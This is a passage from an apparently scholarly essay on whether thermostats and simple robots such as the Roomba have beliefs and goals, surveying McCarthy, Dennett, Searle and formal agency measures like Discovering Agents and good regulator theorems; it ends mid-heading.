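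McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat, to which he ascribes the goal that the room should be OK and three beliefs, one for each line of its switching rule: "the room is too cold", "the room is too hot" and "the room is OK". When the thermostat believes that the room is too cold or too hot, it sends the furnace a message. McCarthy doesn't ascribe to it any opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on, nor any belief that it has beliefs. The thermostat doesn't need to understand the concept "too cold", because we are the ones who put its belief into words.

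McCarthy mentions another scheme, in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He thinks this would suit someone who was worried about errors in the thermometer. If a room settles at 18°C although its owner wants 20°C, the sensor may be reading two degrees too high, or the dial may have slipped by the same amount. With only the three beliefs, the thermostat believes in both cases that a room at 18°C is OK. The second scheme distinguishes the cases, because a thermostat with the faulty sensor believes that the room is at 20°C, while one with the slipped dial believes that the room should be at 18°C.

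McCarthy admits that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs or goals to a thermostat to understand it, and that he includes the example partly as a provocation. He says the benefit is modest but grows when one considers thermostats in general. The same three beliefs and one goal fit both a thermostat with a bimetallic strip and one with a chip.

John McCarthy gave a practical example from the heating in his own house. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but the valve was stuck. Each false belief he considered suggested a part to check, as did the possibility that a controller had the right belief but couldn't act on it.

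He would even say that a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut still knows whether the room is too cold, because describing it this way could help someone repair it. His account differs here from the cyberneticists', since a thermostat that no longer corrects the temperature has no goal in their sense.

### When a program is too big to follow

The approach is more helpful with larger systems. McCarthy discusses time-sharing systems, programs that let many people use one computer at once. If such a system won't run a user's program, it may "believe" that he doesn't want to run it, that the program has just run, or that he has used up his quota. An engineer can test these possibilities without understanding much of the code.

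McCarthy argues that ascribing beliefs to a machine can be useful even when a complete listing of its program is available. A person may know the program perfectly but be unable to observe the machine's current state. Simulating the program may also be far too slow, and no finite number of simulations establishes a general statement about what it will do.

McCarthy extends this argument to an imaginary world based on Conway's Life, a grid of cells that are each either on or off. At each step, an off cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and an on cell stays on if two or three are. People have worked out how to build computers from patterns of these cells, so McCarthy imagines robots that live in the grid and compete with one another. The robots could know the rule and the starting position exactly. But simulating the grid takes them longer than the grid takes to run,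 so they can't use a simulation to predict what a rival will do. McCarthy claims, without proof, that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others.

Nobody needs to describe a thermostat as having beliefs in order to predict what it will do, since anyone can work through its rule before the room warms up. The case for saying that it has beliefs must rest on something else.

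It is also doubtful whether the thermostat meets McCarthy's own test of legitimacy. A woman who believes that her room is too cold may put on a jumper, shut the window, ring her landlord, or say so when asked, whereas a thermostat that "believes" it only signals the furnace. McCarthy could answer that the two descriptions share some information, since both tell us that something has registered the cold and will act against it. A critic will say that the woman's state is a belief because of the wider range of responses that the thermostat lacks.

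### Ruling out the stones

McCarthy proposes that we judge a whole set of ascribed beliefs together, rather than accept any ascription that fits. The beliefs should be reasonably consistent and change sensibly as new information comes in, and the machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. We should also ascribe no more beliefs than we need to explain what the machine does. This rules out stones, because a stone does nothing that a belief would help to explain.

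He compares the method to solving a cryptogram. Nobody proves that a solution is the only one, but if the coded text is long, a second, unrelated solution almost never turns up. A very short text can have several solutions. If each letter stands for another, "XQQ" could be "see", "too", "all" or "egg".

The philosopher Daniel Dennett likes to compare interpreting behaviour to solving a cryptogram, and a thermostat is like a very short cryptogram, which can have more than one solution. McCarthy gives the thermostat three beliefs and explicitly denies it any about whether the heat is on, while Dennett is willing to grant it about six, including one that the boiler is on. Nothing in the thermostat's behaviour seems to settle which of them is right. Such a difference in a person's beliefs would soon show up in something she said or did.

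### Zero and one

McCarthy includes thermostats, even though we don't need beliefs to explain them, because he thinks refusing to count the easy cases is like starting the number system at two. Mathematicians have found that the system makes the most sense with zero and one in it, although someone could say that we don't need a number when there is nothing to count or when we can see that there is only one thing. McCarthy makes this argument in his reply to the philosopher John Searle, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), and at more length in a draft article, *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983).

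A general theory of belief may be simpler if it covers thermostats than if it makes an exception to exclude them. In the same way, including zero and one keeps arithmetic simple. If the numbers started at two, 3 − 2 and 3 − 3 would have no answers, and the rules of subtraction would need exceptions.

The comparison with zero explains why someone who already had such a theory might include trivial cases. It is weaker as an argument that a thermostat has a trivial kind of belief rather than none. Leaving out zero causes trouble in ordinary sums, but it isn't obvious what would go wrong in our account of people if thermostats had no beliefs. Similarly, biologists don't count crystals as a very simple form of life, although crystals grow.

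McCarthy's other examples are about how people learn. In his reply to Searle, he suggests telling a child that a candle held under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot". The child already knows how to fool people, so she can predict that the furnace will go off. Another 1983 draft, *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control placed on a radiator will "think" the whole room is hot and let the bed get cold. McCarthy says that the manufacturer could have left off the quotation marks. He has no patience, though, with people who say "This terminal hates me!" and hit it. He thinks anthropomorphism is good when it expresses something that would be less convenient to say in another way.

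The candle also raises the question of whether the thermostat's belief is about the room or its sensor. In the earlier example of a lamp beside a thermostat, the machine kept its sensor at 20°C while the room cooled. If the belief is about the sensor, it is true even when the candle is there, because the sensor is hot. It is false only if it is about the room. McCarthy's version, in which the belief is about the room, is more useful to people who use the thermostat because they care about the room, but their interests don't settle what the thermostat believes.

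### Dennett's three stances

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what something will do:

- The *physical stance* relies on materials and the laws of physics. For an old thermostat, that means working out how far the metal strip will bend.
- The *design stance* assumes that the thing will work as its designer meant it to. Someone who turns the dial from 20 to 22 expects a warmer room, without having to know about the strip.
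- The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The thermostat wants the room at 22°C and believes that it is at 20°C, so it will turn on the boiler.

Each shortcut saves effort but risks a wrong prediction. Taking the design stance toward an alarm clock means assuming it will work as designed. If someone fills the clock with liquid helium, that assumption no longer holds, and we can predict what the clock will do only from physics.

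Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and "voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to having beliefs. This definition seems too broad, because it could count a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Those beliefs and desires correctly predict that the lectern won't move. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew that it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to match.

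Describing a thermostat as having beliefs and desires is slightly more useful than describing a lectern that way, since a person who doesn't understand the mechanism can learn something by asking what the thermostat wants, though an engineer can't. Dennett rejects the awkward conclusion this suggests, that the thermostat has beliefs for one observer but none for a cleverer one. He says people are free to take the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective matter.

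Dennett tests this with an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If Martians were so good at physics that they could predict human beings particle by particle, they would no more need to attribute beliefs and desires to us than an engineer needs to attribute them to a thermostat. This raises the question of whether we are really believers. Dennett imagines a prediction contest in which a Martian and an ordinary person both overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, asking her husband to pick up some wine on the way home with his boss. The person predicts that a car will arrive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction only after calculating every turn and near-collision along the route. The person's success would look like magic to a Martian who knew nothing of beliefs and desires.

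Dennett concludes that such Martians would be missing a real pattern. The husband could have taken another road or paid in different coins, and the wine would still have arrived. Thermostats have a very small pattern of the same kind. If a chip replaced the metal strip, the heater would still come on when the room got cold. So the description captures something objective, but very little, and "voluminously" is hard to apply to it. Writing later in Philosophy Now, Dennett puts quotation marks around the thermostat's "wants" and "belief", which McCarthy would have left off.

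### Improving the thermostat step by step

Dennett's most detailed argument about thermostats begins by limiting the content of their beliefs. A thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. At most, he says, it can believe that the A is too F and that it should therefore do K. If the same mechanism were connected to a float and a valve, it could control the water level in a tank. Nothing inside it would have changed, but its belief, if it has one, would now be about water.

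He then improves the machine, first giving it an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold they are. Next he gives it some geography, so that if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. He also gives it more to do, such as choosing the fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping.

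Each addition makes the machine harder to move to another job. A plain thermostat could easily be connected to a water tank, but a machine that looks for shivering people and compares fuel prices would be useless there. Eventually we can't think of any other setting in which the machine would work. At that point, Dennett says, we call its states beliefs about heat and about this particular room. He finds "no magic moment" at which a simple thermostat turns into a system that really represents the world around it.

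What a person's beliefs are about also depends partly on her surroundings. Dennett borrows Hilary Putnam's example of Twin Earth, a planet like ours down to the smallest detail. A person moved there in her sleep would carry on as before, but her beliefs about her boiler would now be about a different boiler. It would take a duplicate planet to change what her beliefs are about in this way, while a thermostat needs only a new pair of wires.

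Dennett reverses the order of explanation in the view that a goal requires an internal representation. He first asks whether the intentional stance works, and only then interprets some of the machine's parts as representations, based on how they help produce its behaviour. Even if the stance works, the parts may not correspond neatly to the beliefs we attribute to the machine. Dennett thinks the human brain probably contains something roughly like sentences, but he treats this as a separate hypothesis that could be false.

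The argument gives good reason to doubt that belief begins at any particular step, but it doesn't show that the plain thermostat has beliefs. No single lost hair makes a man bald, yet some men are bald and others aren't. Dennett himself says the differences between thermostats and people are of "great degree", and he introduces the thermostat's beliefs as "going along with the gag".

Someone could also find a boundary by improving the machine in a different way. Dennett adds senses, knowledge and things to do to the thermostat, but never gives it the ability to learn from the results of its actions. Butlin could accept the whole series and still say that a system has goals only once it can learn in that way. Such learning might also develop gradually, but someone defending Dennett's argument would have to show this.

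### Searle's objection

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, quotes McCarthy's remark that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs and treats it as a warning. He mainly argues against the idea that running the right program is enough to have a mind. In his example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese questions in Chinese. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand any of the Chinese, and Searle concludes that a computer running the same program wouldn't either.

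Searle says that he is asserting his view of thermostats without argument. He holds that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that a theory that denies these facts is false. For "that hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, he says, they would have to be capable of being strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious. He adds that if the thermostat has beliefs, then so does almost everything, and we can no longer use a science of the mind to distinguish minds from livers.

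Searle explains that we see our tools as extensions of our purposes, so we naturally apply to a door or an adding machine words that literally apply only to ourselves. He thinks such metaphors prove nothing. (Dennett disagreed that a machine's purposes are always borrowed in this way, but that is a separate dispute.) In a passage from a later book, reproduced in Futility Closet's *Hot Air*, Searle says he admired McCarthy's courage and recalls asking him what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy replied that its beliefs were too hot, too cold and just right.

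McCarthy replied that Searle had misunderstood him. He said he had never claimed that telephones and light switches have beliefs, only that we may ascribe beliefs to a system when this is the best way to express what someone knows about it. The 1979 paper supports him, since he points out in a note that cars are more complex than thermostats, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them. His view therefore does not imply that minds are everywhere, as the objection claims, although many people will find it odd that a theory excludes cars and includes thermostats.

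The reply does not address Searle's starting point, that thermostats plainly lack beliefs. Theories do sometimes overturn what people took for plain fact, as when zoologists concluded from whales' lungs and milk that they weren't fish. McCarthy offers no comparable evidence about thermostats, only the convenience of describing them as having beliefs. Searle had already granted that such talk is natural and denied that this matters.

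Dennett's Martians pose a bigger problem for Searle. Searle says that we would ascribe a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, but would stop if we could account for its behaviour independently, especially if we knew that it ran a program. The Martians can account for *our* behaviour independently, so by the same rule they should stop ascribing minds to us, and they would be wrong. Searle avoids this problem by holding that having a mind depends on the causal powers of the brain, regardless of what anyone must assume to predict a person's behaviour. His position is consistent, but he does not identify those powers, so it offers no test to run on a thermostat.

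### From success to truth

Heider and Simmel's film is a difficult case for anyone who thinks predictive success is all there is to belief. Their own summary uses a few words such as "chases" and "fight" because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. A viewer who stops the film halfway and reasons that the large triangle is an angry bully will probably expect it to go after the other two shapes again, and it does. The intentional description is natural and helps the viewer predict what happens, but the triangle is a piece of cardboard and has no beliefs.

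Dennett could reply that the film contains a real pattern, which comes from the two psychologists who moved the shapes. The large triangle looks angry because they arranged for it to. He could also point out that the description quickly fails when someone interferes. If a viewer covers the flap on the screen with her hand, the triangle "in the house" will move exactly as it did before instead of looking for another way out.

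The thermostat passes this sort of test because it responds as the three beliefs and one goal predict when someone holds a candle under it, opens a window or turns the dial. The Roomba passes for some descriptions and fails for others. "It wants to keep moving and has noticed something on its left" correctly predicts that pressing the left bumper will make it spin right. "It is saving the bedroom for last" may fit what the robot did on one occasion, but it wrongly predicts that the robot will wait outside if someone closes the bedroom door.

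Searle could accept all these results. He would say that they show which descriptions of a machine are reliable, but that describing it as having beliefs is still a metaphor, even when the description is reliable. Dennett would question whether there is anything more to having a belief than being reliably described as having it.

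## Testing whether a goal description earns its place

A goal description will fit anything if we choose the goal after watching what the thing does. Dennett's lectern, for example, supposedly wants to stay where it is. The problem is easiest to see with a *utility function*, a rule that gives outcomes numerical scores, with better outcomes scoring higher. If we score whatever a machine does as 1 and everything else as 0, any machine maximises utility perfectly, including a broken thermostat.

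### Scoring whatever happens as 1

The forum members who argued about the Roomba's purpose in 2009 ran into this problem. One of them claimed that a utility function could model any machine whose behaviour a computer could reproduce, including Roombas and thermostats. The method is to list every action the machine could take next, score each one using the machine's state and sensor readings, and pick the one with the highest score.

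Another member asked him to write down the thermostat's utility function. The questioner could think only of an empty one, which assigns 1 to whatever the thermostat does. He said a real model would state the function and then show how the machine's construction makes it take the actions that maximise that function.

The first member replied that Pythagoras's theorem is a tautology too, and still useful. Separating a machine's utility function from its beliefs shows which part of it is fixed and which part its surroundings can change. That would be worth knowing, but he never separated the two for a thermostat, and he left the discussion because he found it tedious. A third member explained why doing so might not have helped much anyway. Learning that a woman wants to catch a train rules out most of the many things she might do next, but a thermostat can do so little that knowing its goal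 rules out almost nothing.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. One of his examples was a robot that only twitches. If a utility function can rank whole histories of the world, it can assign 1 to the histories in which the robot twitches exactly as it does and 0 to all the others. Saying that a machine maximises a utility function therefore rules out some behaviour only if we limit which functions are allowed or penalise complicated ones.

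### Counting bits

Charging for complexity can be illustrated with two invented machines. The first is a thermostat with three readings (cold, right and hot) and two actions (heater on and heater off). A table of its responses lists one action for each reading. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such tables, so picking one takes three yes-or-no choices, or 3 bits. (This ignores the memory in the switch. Counting it would double the number of situations and make the table 6 bits long.)

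The other machine is a robot in a room of 100 square cells, which can move up, down, left or right from each cell. Recording one of four moves takes 2 bits, so a table of its moves from every cell is 200 bits long. But if the robot always follows a shortest route to the same cell, we can name that cell instead. This takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, plus the fixed length of a planner, a program that works out the route to any cell we name. If the planner is 150 bits long, the goal description is about 157 bits, which is shorter than the table. In a room of 10,000 cells, the table would be 20,000 bits long and the goal description about 163.

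The empty utility function does badly in this comparison. It has to contain the whole table to score the robot's actual move in every cell as 1, so it takes 200 bits plus the length of whatever program reads the scores.

For the thermostat, naming one of the three readings as the target takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. That is 1.4 bits fewer than the table, but nobody can write a planner in 1.4 bits, so the goal description is longer overall unless the person using it already has a planner. Most people do, because they regularly work out what others will do to get what they want, and applying the same skill to a thermostat takes almost no extra effort.

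Naming a real machine's goal often leaves some of its behaviour open. If the target is in the corner of a 10 × 10 room, a robot has two equally good moves in 81 of the cells. If its moves in those cells followed no particular pattern, describing them would take 81 more bits, which would make the table the shorter description again. A goal description also has to be shorter than the shortest mechanical description, which isn't always a table. For example, "Drive forward, and spin when a bumper switch closes" describes the smallest Roomba program in a room of any size.

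### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this contest into a probability. They call a system a *device* if we describe it by a rule from what it senses to what it does, and an *agent* if we describe it by a goal that it pursues more or less competently. Each hypothesis gives some probability to the moves that the system actually made. Starting from even odds, Bayes' theorem then gives

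P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)].

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible goals or many possible rules. If only a few of the rules fit the moves, the average for devices is low, which is how the method penalizes complexity.

They tried it on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypothesis let each move depend on two things, the triangle's last move and what was directly in front of it. That makes 24 situations and 4²⁴ possible rules, about 280 trillion. The agent hypothesis had just four goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for mistakes. The experimenters chose the triangle's path themselves:

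- When it ran in circles for 25 steps, "device" won by hundreds of millions to one.
- When it went straight to the magenta balloon, "agent" won by about 940 to one.
- When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, "agent" won by nearly 100,000 to one.
- When it kept going until it met a wall and then turned, "device" won easily. (The paper's figures for this path don't agree with one another, but they all favour the device.)
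- When it moved at random for 100 steps, "device" got 92%.

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon gave stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was much harder to reach by accident. The method can also strongly favor a hypothesis that predicts poorly. Neither hypothesis predicts the random path well, but their probabilities have to add up to one, so the slightly better one gets most of the total.

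Another path went towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Orseau and colleagues found that it counted as an agent's path only when the agent hypothesis allowed the goal to change. When the hypothesis assumed a single fixed goal, a device was the better explanation.

They say a thermostat is "on the knife edge". The descriptions "if it's colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple, so the probability should be near a half, and the observer's background knowledge will tip it one way or the other. They discuss this case informally, without running the calculation.

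The Roomba resembles the triangle that turned at walls, so it looks like a device. But the triangle result is weaker than it seems, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals tested. The rule explained the path better than "it wants a balloon", which was never a plausible explanation for that path.

The method also doesn't count a machine as a device just because it is reactive. The paper's example is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes a move from the current board without searching ahead. Its mechanical description is a vast list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The Roomba counts as a device because its reactions are few and simple.

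### If the heater cooled the room

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this method looks only at what a system actually does. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but only by accident. They add that a system with a single yes-or-no choice leaves nothing to compress, which is more or less what happened with the thermostat's 3 bits.

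They define an agent as a system that would change its *policy* (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A firm would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would stay the same size if someone fitted a wider pipe.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

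0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

so it should choose right. Now change the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. Choosing right gives

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30,

and a mouse that has learned about the new ice will choose left in order to slide right. Moving most of the cheese to the left-hand square would also change its choice. These changes of policy are what mark the mouse as an agent.

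A further experiment separates what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If it stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a series of such experiments identifies the agents in a system and their goals. These include the assumptions that an agent always chooses the best policy and that it can find out about each change, for instance over many trials. An animal that wanted cheese badly but couldn't learn about the ice would therefore fail the test.

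The thermostat fails too. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler and leaves the wiring unchanged. At 17°C the thermostat switches the cooler on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves it on. With the heater, the thermostat would pass the test for the controlled variable because it would counteract the effect of an open window, but an open window changes the temperature without changing what the switch does. The thermostat's designers would have reversed the wiring if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, although the thermostat alone isn't. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

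They treat systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. The training process counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy if actions had different effects, but the finished policy usually doesn't count as one. They disagree with Butlin, who thinks a vacuum trained to go through the doorway to the dirty kitchen has a goal because of how it learned.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the definition in *Discovering Agents* and calls the result "functional agency" to distinguish it from any claim about experience.

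Passing takes surprisingly little, though. The thermostat's program needs only one more line: "if the room has moved further from the setting after ten minutes, swap the on and off commands." When connected to a cooler, this thermostat makes one mistake and then behaves correctly. One could say that its policy has changed, because it now switches on when the room is hot, or that the policy always included the instruction to swap, in which case nothing has changed and the thermostat still isn't an agent. The facts about the machine are the same either way. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar complaint. The method needs someone to label some variables as *mechanisms*, which set how the other variables behave, but it doesn't explain what makes a variable a mechanism. The same mouse counts as an agent in a diagram with those labels but not in one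 without them.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott and colleagues propose a score rather than a yes-or-no test. It measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

Suppose that a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. To predict the mouse, one assumes that it wants the cheese, adjusts how competent it is, and assumes nothing else, so that its behaviour is otherwise as random as possible. The best such prediction here is an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to what the mouse did, minus the same figure for a coin toss:

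(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions, and one that chose at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. The paper accepts this counterintuitive result because missing the cheese every time is as unlikely to be an accident as finding it every time.

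The same calculation works for a thermostat. In a simple example, the room is too cold half the time and too hot the other half, and it warms by one step when the heater is on and cools by one step when it is off. If the goal is the right temperature, a working thermostat scores the full 0.69 for each decision. A thermostat whose switch has jammed on does the right thing half the time and scores 0. So when someone names the goal beforehand, the score distinguishes a working thermostat from a broken one.

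If nobody knows the goal, the authors take the highest score over a whole set of utility functions. They see that this could bring back the empty function that gives 1 to whatever the system does, and their answer is to rank only things other than the system's own actions. For the mouse that could be whether it gets the cheese, and for the thermostat it could be the temperature of the room. In a large world this is a serious restriction. For the thermostat it hardly restricts anything, because only four fixed rules are possible and each is the best one for some ranking of temperatures:

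| Machine | Too cold | Too hot | Ranking that makes its rule the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | on | off | the right temperature is best |
| Switch jammed on | on | on | the hotter the better |
| Switch jammed off | off | off | the colder the better |
| Wired backwards | off | on | the further from the right temperature the better |

All four score 0.69. To call the thermostat more goal-directed than the jammed switch, we first have to judge that "close to 20°C" is a more sensible goal than "as hot as possible", and the score gives no basis for that judgment. Penalizing complicated utility functions, an alternative MacDermott and colleagues mention, probably wouldn't help much either, because "the hotter the better" is a very simple function.

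The measure was tested in a simulated world of 4 by 10 squares. A robot starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top edge and a wind sometimes blows the robot towards it. When the robot's moves were made more random, its score on the measure fell towards zero, as one would hope.

In another experiment they made the task easier by enlarging the target, and recorded the score of a robot that always played perfectly. The score was 37.8 with a target of one square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. They describe this as a decrease, which is true overall, but the score rose between three squares and four. An easy target gives a lower score because many ways of behaving would reach it, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the robot was aiming for it. When the program was free to choose the utility function, the score stayed between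 32 and 36 for every size of target. The robot always headed for the nearest squares of the target, so a narrower goal described its behavior better than the goal it had been given.

This also applies to the Roomba, which the paper doesn't discuss. Nearly any program that keeps a robot moving and gets it out of corners will eventually cover the floor of a room. So even though the Roomba covers the floor almost every time, its success is poor evidence that covering the floor is its goal. The evidence is better for the thermostat, because flipping its switch at random would not keep the room near 20°C for long.

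The score also depends on where a system spends its time. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the world. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score may only mean that someone measured the wrong variable.

### Does a good regulator contain a model?

With these methods, we decide whether to call something an agent based on what it does, or what it would do if things were different. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made a stronger claim earlier, in the title of their 1970 paper: "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." If that were right, we could conclude from the thermostat's success alone that it has a model of something.

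Conant and Ashby proved something narrower. Suppose the weather is either freezing or mild and a heater can run on high or low. The room reaches 20°C if the heater is on high in freezing weather or on low in mild weather, and some other temperature otherwise. A regulator that always gets 20°C must be on high exactly when it is freezing, so the weather determines the setting. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model only in the sense that the system's state determines the regulator's state, as a place determines a point on a map.

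If the heater had two low settings that produced the same heat, a regulator could pick one of them at random on mild days and keep the room just as steady, but the weather would no longer determine its setting. Conant and Ashby exclude such regulators as unnecessarily complex, so they showed only that the simplest of the best regulators are models, not that every good regulator is. They also judge success only by how predictable the outcome is, as *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains, so a heater that always left the room at 5°C would do as well as one that always left it at 20°C.

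*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) points out that the proof also assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system. A thermostat has no such knowledge, but the power of a smoothly varying heater still tracks the outdoor temperature, much as the theorem describes. No part of the thermostat has to store the relationship between the two.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a result for every regulator, but it uses a different idea of a model. An observer picks a *good set*, the conditions that count as success. In the paper's example, a good thermostat keeps the room between 19°C and 25°C. A system is a good regulator if the good set contains some range of starting points that the system never leaves once it starts there. The paper shows that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having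 beliefs about its surroundings, which it updates as its sensor readings change. These beliefs only separate what is possible from what isn't, without assigning probabilities.

It is easiest to see how this works in whole degrees. Suppose that the room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one when it is off. The thermostat switches on at 19°C or below, switches off at 21°C or above, and otherwise leaves the heater alone. Once it has settled down, it goes through four situations over and over:

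- heater on, room at 19°C
- heater on, room at 20°C
- heater off, room at 21°C
- heater off, room at 20°C

An observer can now say that when the heater is on, the thermostat believes the room is at 19°C or 20°C, and when the heater is off, it believes the room is at 20°C or 21°C. These beliefs are always true, and they change at the right moments.

But another observer could start from a wider range. The temperature would stay within the good set if the room were anywhere from 19°C to 24°C with the heater on, or from 20°C to 25°C with it off. This observer would say that when the heater is on, the thermostat believes the room is between 19°C and 24°C. Both interpretations of the same switch satisfy the definition. A theorem of this kind is compatible with both McCarthy's three beliefs and Dennett's six or so.

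Virgo and colleagues regard models as something an observer imposes on a system, although they think the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. The observer also chooses the good set, meaning the conditions that count as success, and a careless choice makes the result trivial. If every possible condition counts as success, a stone is a good regulator. Their definitions are also nearly symmetrical between the system and its surroundings, so an observer could equally treat the room as the regulator and attribute to it beliefs about the thermostat.

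The beliefs may be trivial even when the good set is sensible. Suppose a heater with no controls happens to suit its room, so that the temperature stays at 20°C. The heater has only one internal state, so an observer can attribute only one belief to it, which never changes. By this reasoning, machines such as Braitenberg's vehicles, which seem to do their jobs without a model, do have one in the new sense, but it may contain almost nothing.

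Later work has mostly applied these results or reworked them. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* uses the 2025 theorem and stresses that the "model" is an observer's interpretation, not a representation inside the system. *The Algorithmic Regulator* returns to description length, comparing how far the record of outcomes can be compressed when the regulator is on and when it is off. The temperature record of a room with a working thermostat is easy to compress ("about 20°C all winter"), while an unheated room's record is harder to compress because it follows every change in the weather. If the difference is large and lasting, the regulator and its surroundings very likely have more than a little information in common. That seems right for a thermostat, but the information could simply be what an engineer knew about heaters and built into the wiring.

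*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that a thermostat contains a model of the room's temperature in the sense of the 1970 theorem, and adds that nobody concludes from this that the thermostat is conscious. The paper did not have to accept that much, since the theorem does not cover every good regulator. Its point still holds, because even if regulating something did require a model, a model of this kind would be a very small part of a mind.

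### Two thermostats with the same behaviour

One thermostat has a dial set to 20°C, which holds an electrical contact in place. A second has no dial, and its maker shaped the metal strip so that it always switches at 20°C. As long as nobody touches the dial, the two switch their heaters on and off at the same temperatures. Orseau and colleagues would give them the same probability of being agents, and MacDermott and colleagues would give them the same score. Both would fail if someone swapped the heater for a cooler, and an observer could attribute the same beliefs to both. But the position of the contact in the first thermostat is a fairly good candidate for a represented goal, and the second has nothing equivalent.

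Changing the effects of a machine's actions can sometimes reveal how it chooses them. Suppose two robots take the same path across the 100 cells, but one looks up its moves in a table while the other plans its route to a stored target. If someone reverses the wheels and the planning robot can detect the change, it will work out new moves, whereas the other will keep following its table and hit a wall. But this test isn't conclusive either, because an engineer could have stored a second table for reversed wheels.

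MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that looking inside a system might identify its goals more reliably than observing its behaviour. They chose to measure behaviour because researchers still understand very little of what goes on inside a large neural network. A thermostat doesn't present this problem, because we can open it and see how it works.

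## Behaviour in situations the designer did not foresee

Someone who thinks that a Roomba wants a clean floor will predict its behaviour quite well in an ordinary room. She will expect the floor to be cleaner after an hour, and she will expect the robot to get past a chair in its way and clean the other side. Both predictions will be right, even though the program only makes the robot drive forward and spin when it bumps into something. The designers chose a program that leaves floors clean in the kind of room they had in mind, so in such a room the robot behaves almost as it would if it were pursuing a clean floor.

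A reactive robot's behaviour must sometimes differ from what its apparent goal would require, because the robot does the same thing in any two situations that produce the same sensor readings and leave the same few numbers in its memory. Dirty carpet, clean carpet, a puddle of milk and empty air all leave both bumper switches open, so a robot with only the Cruise and Escape behaviours drives forward in every case. Anything that wanted a clean floor would have reason to treat these situations differently.

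### In the air and with a can of paint

A forum member in a 2009 argument about Roombas said that if someone lifted the robot off the ground, it would carry on as though it were cleaning a room that didn't exist. That is true of a robot with only Cruise and Escape. The robots iRobot sells stop when lifted, because their wheels drop and trip a switch that turns off the motors. But this is another fixed response. If someone wedges the wheels in place and tapes white paper over the sensors that detect stairs, the robot should keep running in mid-air.

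Another trick from the same discussion was to replace the suction with a can of black spray paint. The robot then covers the floor as thoroughly as before and leaves it black. A third was to put the robot on a surface that gives off dust when brushed. If each pass picks up 30 grams of dust and scrapes 40 grams loose, the patch has 100 grams more dust on it after ten passes. A model with a dirt sensor would do worst here, because it might stay on the patch until the battery ran out.

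### A robot that shoots at blue

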